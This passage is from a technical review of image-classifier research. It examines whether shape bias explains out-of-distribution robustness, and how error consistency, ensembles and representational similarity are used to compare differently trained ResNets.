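Both methods also shifted answers towards shape on cue-conflict images made from Tiny ImageNet and improved accuracy on stylised versions of its photographs. The gain on renditions is weak evidence of better OOD generalisation, because explicit guidance raised ordinary accuracy by 6.9 points and ImageNet-R accuracy by only 4.4, and Gowda and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness.

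It is also unclear how much the language contributes. In the face dataset, the network has to classify gender, and hair colour is a misleading cue. Explicit guidance raised accuracy by 10.8 points with correct descriptions and by 7.6 points with deliberately mismatched ones. With only two classes, the table of description similarities contains just one informative number, so it can convey little of what the descriptions mean. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, mismatched descriptions reduced accuracy below that of standard training, while correct ones raised it slightly. Gowda and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the content of the descriptions, but these results support that conclusion better for CIFAR-10 than for faces.

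It is also unclear how much implicit guidance benefits from the language model's knowledge of language. When Gowda and colleagues shuffled the model's pretrained weights, which should destroy that knowledge, accuracy on faces still rose by 9.7 points, compared with 14.6 points with the original weights. A block with random weights did worse than standard training, so something about the pretrained weights helps, but most of the benefit may come from their general size and spread. Gowda and colleagues suggest that the block may act as an attention filter that directs the network to meaningful parts of an image. However, the block receives only one combined vector per image, so its attention layers have no separate image parts to compare.

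The datasets are also small. The largest, ImageNet-100, has a tenth of ImageNet's classes. Explicit guidance raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 71.5% to 80.6%, but a vision transformer's only from 54.8% to 56.2%. On CIFAR-10, guidance helped most when few training images were available, so its benefit may shrink on full ImageNet or a web-scale dataset.

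## Does shape bias explain generalisation?

Stylised pictures, strong augmentation and weak adversarial perturbations can all raise a network's shape bias, and all can raise its accuracy on at least some kinds of unfamiliar image. Many researchers have concluded that these networks generalise better because they use shape. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Shape survives the shifts that alter texture.
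2. Some kinds of training raise shape bias.
3. The same kinds of training raise OOD accuracy.
4. Therefore, the rise in shape bias causes the rise in OOD accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues made this argument about Stylized-ImageNet, taking the lower error on ImageNet-C as a sign that stylised training improves robustness very generally. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) adds evidence from adversarial training and jigsaw puzzles, which a network can solve only by using overall structure. The paper considers whether texture bias is a common cause of failures under distribution shift, corruption and attack.

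Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Training on distorted images could make texture unreliable, which raises shape bias, and separately teach the network to handle distortion, which raises OOD accuracy. Shape bias would then be a by-product of the training rather than the cause of the higher accuracy. To test this, researchers need training that changes shape bias without changing robustness, or the reverse.

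### When shape survives and when it doesn't

Whether shape or texture holds up better under distortion depends on the object and the type of distortion. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) used 64 animal classes and 64 classes of man-made objects from ImageNet, with about 1,300 images per class. They isolated shape with an edge detector or a map that highlights regions unlike their surroundings, and isolated texture by cutting each image into 16, 64 or 256 squares and shuffling them. They trained ResNet-50s on either cue and tested them on the same cue, with and without the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions.

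| Classes | Shape | Texture | Shape, corrupted | Texture, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 69% | 74% | 25% | 28% |
| Man-made objects | 71% | 62% | 34% | 19% |

Texture was the better cue for recognising animals, even in corrupted images, while shape was better for man-made objects. Networks trained on ordinary photographs showed a similar division, with texture bias on cue-conflict images of 81% for a network trained on the animals and 54% for one trained on the objects. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people define man-made objects by their function, which depends on shape, and animals by their internal structure, which shape reflects less well.

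The cues are only roughly separated, because a sixteenth of a photograph can still show a whole eye or ear, and an edge detector picks up a leopard's spots as well as its outline. But the result undermines the idea that shape is always the safer cue, especially for a dataset with as many dog breeds as ImageNet.

For the second experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained two networks on all 128 classes. They replaced half of one network's photographs with shape versions and half of the other's with shuffled versions. The shape-biased network averaged 45.6% accuracy on corrupted images, against 41.3% for the texture-biased network. It was more accurate on ten of the 15 corruptions, leading by about 9 to 11 points on the three kinds of noise. The texture-biased network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic transformation, which bends the picture. Its lead was 6.6 points on zoom blur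 and 3.9 on elastic transformation, but only 0.3 on defocus blur.

Blurring and bending both damage outlines, so these exceptions make sense, though Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the blurred and bent images may simply be more like the shuffled training images. The exceptions weaken the first step of the argument only a little, since training on shape images gave better results in most cases. A more serious problem is that the comparison includes no network trained on photographs alone, so it doesn't show whether the shape images helped or the shuffled images did harm.

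*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found a different pattern among networks trained with various augmentations. As shape bias rose, robustness to style changes usually rose too, but robustness to noise fell. The two papers may group distortions differently, but if shape bias determined robustness to noise, we would expect it to have the same effect in both. The disagreement is easier to understand if robustness to noise depends on the particular training images.

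### More shape bias without more robustness

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tried to raise shape bias without stylising photographs. They used 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50, to make many training runs practical. An edge-detection network turned each photograph into a black-and-white line drawing, called an edge map. They trained the ResNet-18 on edge maps for 75 epochs, then on edge maps and photographs together for another 75.

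They also randomised style inside the network. Whenever it processed a photograph, this step replaced the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature map X with random numbers:

X_new = σ_random · (X − μ) / σ + μ_random

AdaIN does the same with the statistics of a painting. Here σ_random lies between 0.1 and 1 and μ_random between −1 and 1, so the network can't rely on the photograph's own style.

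Other training sets isolated the components of stylised photographs. Stylised edge maps have a painting's style but none of the photograph's texture. Blending them half and half with the original photographs restores that texture. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences in in-distribution accuracy don't complicate this comparison as they do many others.

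| Training images (all networks also trained on photographs) | Matches shape | Matches texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
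| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The shape-bias column is calculated from the matches, which are out of 100 cue-conflict images. Training on edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75%, but accuracy on corrupted images fell by almost three percentage points. Training on the blended images produced the most robust network, but its shape bias was lower than with any other altered training set. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from varied styles on otherwise natural images, and that shape bias is mostly an unrelated by-product.

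Their claim that the edge-map network is more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs depends on how one measures shape bias. They compare the number of shape matches, which is 46 for the edge-map network and 34 for the stylised network. The usual ratio reverses the order, to 75% and 94%, because the edge-map network still matches the texture fairly often. Their other test supports their ordering. When they cut photographs into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, the edge-map network's accuracy fell to 28% and the stylised network's to 36%, so the edge-map network depends more on layout. Their central result holds by either measure, since edge maps greatly raised shape bias but brought no robustness to corruption.

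However, a network trained on edge maps may learn to look for thin lines, and may therefore struggle with noise, which adds false edges, and blur, which weakens real ones. The experiment refutes the claim that any increase in shape bias improves robustness, but it does not show whether a network that used broad masses and silhouettes would do better. The main experiments also used only 25,784 training images, although Mummadi and colleagues report similar findings with 200 classes and with ResNet-50 and other architectures.

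In a further test, they froze the convolutional filters of the network trained on photographs and adjusted only the scaling and shifting values in its normalisation layers, using images with one type of corruption at a time. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% on Gaussian blur and from 61% to 83% on speckle noise. Adjusting the same values on stylised photographs raised the number of shape matches from 63 to 130 out of 400. Because the network had trained on each corruption before being tested on it, the accuracy figures don't measure OOD generalisation. The results suggest that a standard network already has features that withstand corruption and features that respond to shape, but gives both little weight. A training method could increase the weight of one set without the other, which would explain how shape bias can change without a matching change in robustness, and vice versa.

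### Forty-eight networks with one architecture

Gavrikov and Keuper approached the question through correlations across many training methods. They point out that earlier studies often compared different architectures, looked at a single type of training, or copied scores from papers that had prepared the test images differently. Their own 48 networks are all unmodified ResNet-50s, and they ran every test on one system with the same image preparation. The networks fall into seven groups:

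- one baseline with the original recipe
- 12 with data augmentation
- three with stylised images
- 15 from an adversarial training series, including one with a budget of zero
- six with contrastive learning
- ten with newer training recipes
- one whose convolutional filters stayed random while the other weights trained.

Accuracy was averaged within each of four kinds of test. The in-distribution tests were ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and a relabelled version of ImageNet's validation images. The robustness tests were ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet tested "concepts", and a PGD attack tested adversarial robustness. For each kind, the Spearman rank correlation between shape bias and average accuracy counted as significant if randomly reshuffling the values would produce one as large less than 5% of the time.

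The clearest result was that accuracy on ordinary, in-distribution photographs fell steadily as shape bias rose, with no major exceptions. On the other tests, the adversarially trained networks followed the inverted U described earlier, which a rank correlation can't capture. Among the remaining networks, shape bias correlated moderately and positively with the concept score, but not with robustness or resistance to attack.

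A few of the published measurements show how little shape bias predicts by itself.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer torchvision recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 41.6% |
| Original recipe | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% |
| Noise added to images | 51% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 36.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 | 54% | 69.1% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
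| Stylized-ImageNet only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Three of these networks have a shape bias just above 50%, yet their accuracy on ImageNet-C ranges from 37.5% to 59.5%. The torchvision network has a lower shape bias than the original and performs better on every test in the table.

Results can look different within a single group. Among the 12 augmentation networks, the published values give a rank correlation of about 0.6 between shape bias and ImageNet-C accuracy, so someone who studied only augmentation could reasonably think that shape bias improves robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper make the broader point that earlier findings often held for one type of training or one benchmark but disappeared in a wider comparison.

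Only strongly texture-biased networks improved much on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that some texture bias may be necessary to overcome misleading shapes. But higher ImageNet accuracy may explain the improvement instead. The successful networks mostly used the newer recipes, which also produced the highest ImageNet accuracy, and accuracy on ImageNet-A rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy. The most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, scored 10.4 points below the best one, whose shape bias was 17%.

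### What the correlations can hide

The study measures raw accuracy rather than effective robustness, which could hide a benefit from shape bias. Networks with more shape bias tend to be less accurate on ordinary photographs, and networks that are less accurate there are usually less accurate on other test sets too. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet is 16 points less accurate than the original on ImageNet, but only 1.3 points less accurate on ImageNet-C and four points more accurate on ImageNet-R. It therefore does better on both than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest. The correlations with raw accuracy don't show whether shape bias predicts effective robustness across all 48 networks.

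The link with the concept score has the opposite problem, because the score exaggerates how well the most shape-biased networks handle new kinds of picture. One of its three tests is Stylized-ImageNet, and two of the networks had trained on Stylized-ImageNet without later training on photographs alone. Both score about 91% on that test, compared with 37% for the original network. Across the three tests, each averages about 54%, the highest in the study. Without Stylized-ImageNet, their averages fall to about 35% and 36%, below the 40% of the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

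Adversarial training also strongly influences the overall correlations. Almost a third of the networks were trained this way, and they are closer to one experiment repeated at 15 settings than to 15 independent examples. Gavrikov and Keuper say that their data can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect. They also caution against applying the results beyond ImageNet. Shape may matter less in diagnosing skin cancer, for instance.

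Li, Yu and colleagues provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison among the 48. They trained two networks on the same kind of mixed picture, one with shape labels and the other with texture labels. The shape-labelled network scores 47.6% on ImageNet-C, compared with 41.8% for the texture-labelled network and 41.1% for the original. As with sketches, varied styles alone evidently weren't enough to improve the score much, which complicates the account by Mummadi and colleagues.

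This is probably the best evidence that learning to use shape can help with corruption as well as with drawings. It gives less support to shape bias as a measure. The shape labels raised shape bias only from 21% to 28%, but they raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 6.5 points. Edge maps raised shape bias much more but slightly reduced robustness. Learning to ignore surface changes that don't alter the class may be what helps, and the cue-conflict score measures this only loosely.

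### Frequency and the critical band

Shape bias predicted little, but another property might predict more. Gavrikov and Keuper tested two measures of spatial frequency. Low-frequency bias is accuracy on low-pass images divided by ordinary accuracy, the same ratio they used for the adversarially trained networks. High-frequency bias is the equivalent ratio for high-pass images. Both are averaged over four filters. The low-pass filters keep the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the frequency range, and the high-pass filters remove it. A value of 1 means that filtering does not reduce average accuracy. Low-frequency bias correlated with shape bias at 0.66, so the two are related but far from interchangeable.

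Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias correlated meaningfully only with resistance to adversarial attacks. This fits with the fact that attacks on ImageNet networks mostly alter high frequencies. When the adversarially trained networks were excluded, low-frequency bias correlated moderately and positively with performance on every kind of test except the in-distribution ones, although networks with similar low-frequency bias often differed widely in accuracy.

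More surprisingly, high-frequency bias had moderate to strong positive correlations with everything except resistance to attack, where the correlation was negative. People can make out almost nothing in the high-pass images without increased contrast, and even the best network recognised only about 9% of them on average.

Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the correlation between high-frequency bias and accuracy is somewhat deceptive, because accuracy rises as networks begin to use high frequencies and then levels off or falls. The correlation also largely reflects a difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Thirteen of the 15 networks in the adversarial series have a high-frequency bias that rounds to zero, and no other network does. Many of those thirteen also have poor accuracy on photographs and corrupted images, for reasons that may have little to do with high frequencies.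 The correlation could also arise because some ImageNet classes have distinctive patterns at certain frequencies that networks can use as shortcuts. Gavrikov and Keuper think it unlikely that so many different test sets share the same shortcuts, but most of these sets reuse ImageNet's photographs or its classes.

The critical band is the range of frequencies in which noise most disrupts recognition. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues introduced this comparison between people and networks in 2023, and Gavrikov and Keuper describe how it works:

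1. Convert photographs to greyscale and lower their contrast.
2. Add noise confined to a narrow range of frequencies, at several strengths.
3. Find the combinations of frequency and strength at which accuracy drops below a threshold.
4. Fit a bell-shaped curve to these combinations.

The curve has three properties: its width (bandwidth), the frequency at its middle, and the network's sensitivity to noise at its peak. People's critical band on ImageNet photographs is about one octave wide, so its highest frequency is about twice its lowest. Networks have much wider bands, so noise that hardly affects people can mislead networks. Subramanian and colleagues found that the band's properties correlated strongly with shape bias, and with resistance to attack among adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training brought networks' shape bias closer to people's, but it also widened their bands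 further beyond the human width.

Gavrikov and Keuper adapted the test because adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images even without added noise. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy without noise, used all 50,000 validation images instead of about 30 per condition, and scored all 1,000 classes. Networks with narrower bands tended to be more accurate on ordinary and corrupted photographs, while those with wider bands tended to resist attack better, though there were many outliers. The bands' middle frequency did not correlate with results on any test, and peak sensitivity was so close to 1 for most networks that it hardly distinguished them.

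The measurement looks coarse. AugMix, PixMix and several contrastive networks have exactly the same published values for all three properties, although they differ greatly in training and accuracy. The correlations also disappeared with the original scoring method, except among adversarially trained networks. A narrow band may help a network generalise, but these measurements are weak evidence for it.

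### Why the sign reverses

Studies that compare shape bias with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs have reached opposite conclusions, and Kim and colleagues reproduced both. More accurate networks had a stronger texture preference on cue-conflict images when the training of a ResNet-50 was varied, but a stronger shape preference when the architecture was varied and the training held fixed. Both results concern accuracy on new ImageNet images, so neither shows that relying on shape or texture helps with unfamiliar kinds of image.

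The networks at each end help explain the reversal. Among the ResNet-50s, adversarially trained networks have the highest shape biases, but they lose accuracy on photographs as their perturbation budget grows. The most accurate ones used mixed augmentation, which leaves shape bias near 20%. Among the architectures, BagNets and older CNNs have low accuracy and low shape bias. The table gives some examples. The receptive field is the theoretical maximum, in pixels.

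| Architecture | Receptive field | ImageNet | Shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 64.2% | 6% | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 212 | 73.4% | 11% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 76.1% | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 78.3% | 29% | 0.64 | 0.52 |

Networks with larger receptive fields were more sensitive to shape (a rank correlation of 0.94), and those with smaller ones were more sensitive to texture (0.91). A larger receptive field may therefore help a CNN both use outlines and classify photographs more accurately. The deeper networks have other advantages too, so this explanation is only plausible, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

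On the REFINED-BIAS images, which show one cue at a time, stronger shape preference went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Across training recipes, sensitivity to each cue also rose with accuracy, which fits Kim and colleagues' conclusion that networks do better when they can use both shape and texture. Across CNN architectures, however, the table shows that texture sensitivity fell as accuracy rose, so the conclusion doesn't hold there. Kim and colleagues also found that sensitivity to both cues rose with accuracy within the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, but the main comparison includes only three models from each family, so this adds little evidence.

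Some of the correlation is also to be expected, because the score depends on naming the correct class, and a network that is better at ImageNet will probably be better at recognising clocks and strawberries in any form. Greater sensitivity to both cues could therefore be more a sign of general competence than a cause of it.

Quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, shows why it is useful to measure sensitivity to shape and texture separately. As Kim and colleagues reduced ResNets from 32 bits towards two, ImageNet accuracy fell and the networks became less sensitive to both cues. Their shape bias on cue-conflict images rose, however, so judged by that score alone they seemed to become more human-like.

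### Sensitivity and unfamiliar images

Kim and colleagues tested many of the same networks as Gavrikov and Keuper, so the table can list their sensitivity scores beside OOD accuracy for six ResNet-50s. A1 and A3 are the longest and shortest training recipes from *ResNet strikes back*, and PRIME is an augmentation built from a few simple random distortions.

| Training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
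|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.56 | 0.57 | 41.1% | 36.2% |
| A3 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 41.0% | 35.9% |
| A1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 40.6% |
| Newer torchvision recipe | 0.75 | 0.74 | 50.0% | 41.6% |
| DeepAugment | 0.71 | 0.52 | 54.4% | 42.3% |
| PRIME | 0.80 | 0.53 | 55.3% | 42.2% |

Networks trained with DeepAugment and PRIME do best on unfamiliar images. They have high shape sensitivity and slightly less texture sensitivity than the original network. Across the 20 networks that were in both studies and had no adversarial training, the published figures show that ImageNet-C accuracy has a rank correlation of roughly 0.55 with shape sensitivity and 0.1 with texture sensitivity. Robustness therefore seems more closely related to the ability to recognise shape than to a preference for shape.

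But this is a correlation among 20 networks, eight of which used closely related recipes. A3 is a clear exception, with shape sensitivity well above the original network's but no better OOD accuracy. Augmentation could also improve both scores by helping a network handle unfamiliar pictures in general, including the line drawings in REFINED-BIAS, without shape being the reason.

### Using more than one cue

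If different distortions damage different cues, a network that can use several cues should be able to rely on those that remain intact. Qiu and colleagues tested this by dividing AugMix's nine operations into two sets. One set changes tone and colour, which should encourage the use of shape. The other rotates, shifts or slants the picture, which should make shape less reliable. They trained one network with each set and a third with all nine operations.

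| Test images | Tone and colour only | Movement only | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | 58.1% | 55.4% | 61.5% |
| Impulse noise | 49.7% | 38.5% | 54.4% |
| Snow | 47.6% | 45.5% | 52.6% |
| Defocus blur | 46.4% | 57.1% | 54.9% |
| Elastic transformation | 64.4% | 69.6% | 68.4% |
| Contrast | 68.9% | 45.1% | 63.3% |
| Pixelation | 65.5% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

The full set has the best average and is best or joint best on seven of the 15 corruptions. It beats both specialised networks on noise and snow, which suggests that the two kinds of training can complement each other. One of the specialised networks does better on the other eight, where Qiu and colleagues think an unreliable cue can make the combined prediction worse.

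The average may be higher simply because nine operations produce more varied training images than four or five. The comparison can't rule this out, and it didn't measure how much each network relied on shape or texture. Li and colleagues' gains from averaging a shape-labelled and a texture-labelled network may also have a simpler explanation.

Even some of the work that favours shape doesn't recommend maximising shape bias. According to Mummadi and colleagues, *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* describes a "sweet spot" between shape and texture for networks that must work across several kinds of image. *Shape Prior is Not All You Need* (2022) similarly concludes from Hermann and colleagues' work that raising shape awareness alone doesn't always give the best performance.

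Any fixed balance between shape and texture would still be wrong for some images. Texture is more useful for recognising a blurred cat, for example, while shape is more useful for a cup in the snow. Qiu and colleagues therefore designed a network with separate outputs for shape, texture and both together, and a component that learns how to weight them for each image. They report that it outperformed other popular augmentation methods on corrupted, adversarially attacked and restyled images. The design relies on the network weighting the cues correctly for images unlike those it was trained on, which is itself a problem of OOD generalisation.

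## Comparing and grouping differently trained models

Two networks with the same ImageNet accuracy and shape bias can still misclassify different images. Both scores are averages, so they don't show whether a new training recipe has produced a different classifier or nearly the same one. Researchers therefore compare which images the networks get wrong and how their hidden layers respond, and check whether the differences grow as the recipes become less similar.

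### Agreement on errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, based error consistency, the measure of shared errors beyond chance, on Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what two classifiers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would reach if their errors were independent:

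expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose two networks each classify 80% of the images correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), two equally accurate networks would have a kappa of 0.5 if the second copied the first on half of the images and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

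Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 ImageNet-trained CNNs with ten people on cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. They also tested CORnet-S, a CNN modelled on the primate visual system. The table gives kappa on the cue-conflict images, and values for comparisons involving people are averages over those people.

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.71 |
| Two people | 0.33 |
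| AlexNet and a person | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.07 |

On all three kinds of image, the CNNs agreed with each other more than people did. Networks from the same family, such as two ResNets, agreed somewhat more on average than networks from different families. But the highest kappa, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in family, depth and the way their layers connect. These networks were all trained on the same photographs and labels, so architecture alone evidently did little to make their errors differ.

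More accurate networks made errors that were more like human errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict images. On ordinary photographs, their errors were less like human errors, although that test had only two human participants.

A high kappa doesn't prove that two networks use the same cues. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that work differently but always produce the same sorted list. A kappa near zero is more informative. It suggests that two classifiers use different strategies, because classifiers with the same strategy should find the same images difficult.

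Kappa also does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If one network classifies an elephant as a knife and another classifies it as a clock, kappa counts this as agreement.

### How reliable kappa is

Kappa corrects for accuracy only partly, because two classifiers with different accuracies can't fail on exactly the same images. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the CNNs 54%. At those accuracies, kappa can't exceed 0.56, even if the network fails on every image that the person misses. With accuracies of 95% and 60%, the limit is 0.15. If one classifier makes no errors and the other makes some, kappa is 0. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so some of the gap between human–human and human–network agreement may come from this limit.

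Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimated the noise by bootstrapping, which means recalculating kappa many times on random draws of images from the test set, with repeats allowed. The middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval. In their simulations, this interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly as large as the reported difference between people and networks. The line-drawing and silhouette tests have only 160 images each.

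A reanalysis of the 52 networks from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* upheld the main finding that people agreed with each other more than the networks agreed with people. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The overall order was more stable, since about 94% of network pairs kept their order when the images were resampled. In Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, a CLIP-trained transformer came first on error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second.

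This criticism therefore applies only to small differences. In *Partial success*, for example, a standard ResNet-50 tested on line drawings agreed much more with VGG-16 than with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, and that gap is far too large to be noise. On silhouettes the gap was only 0.04, which is too small to establish with 160 images.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per classifier, accuracies near 75% and never above 90%, and a confidence interval for every value. Researchers still use the measure; *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), for example, includes it as one of three metrics for comparing error patterns.

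### Networks that trained further apart

Earlier studies found that accurate networks make similar predictions and rarely fail on images that weaker networks get right. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, suspected this was because most of those networks had been trained in similar ways. They collected 82 networks, compared each with a ResNet-50 trained with RandAugment, and ordered the pairs by how much their training differed.

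Their measure, error inconsistency, is the share of images that exactly one of the two networks classifies correctly, or 1 minus the observed agreement. In the main comparison, they used only networks with 74% to 78% ImageNet accuracy. This keeps the expected agreement between about 0.62 and 0.66, so higher inconsistency generally means a lower kappa.

Inconsistency rose steadily from the top row of the table to the bottom. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the features of both networks were pooled and ranked by how different they were from one another, and a linear classifier was fitted to the top-ranked features.

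| Difference from the ResNet-50 | Networks | Features needed for 76% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights only | – | 2,304 |
| Settings such as learning rate and weight decay | 51 | 2,057 |
| Architecture | 17 | 1,392 |
| Objective | 2 | – |
| Training data | 12 | 512 |

A network trained on different data adds features that the ResNet-50 lacks, so the classifier needs fewer features. Retraining the ResNet-50 from new random weights mostly duplicates the features it already has.

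An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, benefits when those networks make different errors. When only one of two networks is right about an image, the ensemble usually gives the more confident network's answer. Pairs with more different training recipes had more such images, and their ensembles also got a larger share of them right. Combining the ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) with ALIGN (75.5%), which was trained on captioned web images, gave 83.4%, almost seven points more than the ResNet-50 alone.

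The gain arises because each network tends to be more confident on the images that it alone gets right. The ResNet-50 was better than a version of CLIP on natural classes and worse on classes of human-made things. Two networks with different architectures also specialised to some degree, but not in particular groups of classes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that the split between CLIP and the ResNet-50 reflects how their training sets were collected. Differences in cue use could also contribute, because Qiu and colleagues found shape more useful for man-made objects and texture more useful for animals, but the ensemble study didn't measure cue use.

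Combining a network with a much weaker one can improve accuracy if their training was different enough. Adding a CLIP model with 63.3% accuracy to a ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a network with 82.9% accuracy and repeatedly added whichever network improved the ensemble most, choosing only from networks with at most 77.4% accuracy. The ensemble reached 86.7%, though that figure is somewhat optimistic if they chose its members using the same images as the final test.

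Very different training recipes can produce classifiers that differ in more than their scores. It is less clear how much of this comes from the data and how much from the objective. Only two networks were trained on ImageNet with a different objective, and many of the networks trained on other data, including CLIP and ALIGN, also used a different objective. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the networks with the most unusual errors tended to differ in both data and objective.

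### Similarity in the hidden layers

Two networks can also give the same answers for different internal reasons. Comparing their hidden layers unit by unit doesn't work, because unit 7 in one network has no counterpart in the other, and the layers may differ in size. Representational similarity avoids the problem by comparing how each network relates images to one another. If each network responds similarly to two cat photographs and differently to an elephant, their representations are alike in that respect, whichever units are involved.

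Centred kernel alignment (CKA) turns this into a number:

1. Record each unit's activity for every image, and subtract the unit's average over the images. This is the centring.
2. For each pair of images i and j, multiply the two activities of every unit and add up the products. The result is a table of image similarities, K for one network and L for the other.
3. Compare the two tables entry by entry:

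CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

The result is 1 if the tables are identical up to a scale factor and 0 if they are unrelated.

The CKA between two networks can depend heavily on the images used to compare them. For example, two networks might each have a single hidden unit whose activity is +1 for a photograph of a cat and −1 for a photograph of an elephant. On any mixture of such photographs, their CKA is 1, even if one network responds to shape and the other to texture. For the cat with elephant skin, the shape-based network's activity is +1 and the texture-based network's is −1. If the networks are compared on three pictures, one of a cat, one of an elephant and the cat with elephant skin, their CKA is only 0.25.

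*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) studies how the similarity between real models' representations depends on the test images. It starts from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that recent large models converge on a shared representation as they improve, whatever their objective and data. If similarity varies with the test images, some of this convergence could come from the datasets researchers usually choose. The paper finds that the training objective is a crucial factor in whether similarities measured on one dataset hold on another. The link between similar representations and similar behaviour also varied by dataset and was strongest on those covering a single domain.

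This result concerns how stable the similarities between networks are rather than which networks resemble each other, so it doesn't quite show that networks cluster by objective. In related work, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) compared networks' representations with people's judgements of which objects are alike. Architecture and model size had almost no effect on the match, while the training data and the objective had much larger effects. But two networks can match human judgements equally well and still differ from them in different ways, so a similar match doesn't mean that the networks belong in the same cluster.

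Models can differ internally and still behave similarly. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the same network trained from different random seeds often ends up with substantial internal differences, yet even CNNs with different architectures make very similar errors.

Model metamers test which image differences a network is insensitive to. To make one, a researcher starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen layer responds almost exactly as it does to a reference image, such as a photograph of an elephant. Later layers then also respond almost identically to the two images, however different they look to a person. Feather and colleagues (2023) found that metamers made from the late layers of many vision models were often completely unrecognisable to people. Some changes to the models, including adversarial training, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but still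 not as recognisable as they were to the models.

Other networks, like people, often failed to recognise a network's metamers, and the ones they did recognise were generally those that people recognised. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences between images that other networks detect and that the task doesn't require it to ignore. Two networks with the same accuracy and shape bias could still differ in what they ignore.

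### Fifty-six recipes for one architecture

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 56 training strategies using the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training data (ImageNet). It measures OOD detection, which means flagging images from unknown classes, so its results provide little evidence about OOD generalisation. The study tests every network with each of 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images. Its main score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a random familiar image a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%.

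More accurate classifiers were somewhat better at detection, as researchers often assume, but only among networks below the original recipe's 76.2% accuracy, where the rank correlation was 0.38. At or above that accuracy, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Over all networks it was 0.04, which hides the positive correlation among the less accurate ones.

Most networks in the low-accuracy range were adversarially trained, so the rise there may reflect smaller perturbation budgets as much as higher accuracy. The decline in the high-accuracy range is very weak. Its p-value is tiny, but probably only because the calculation treats thousands of combinations of network, detector and test set as separate observations.

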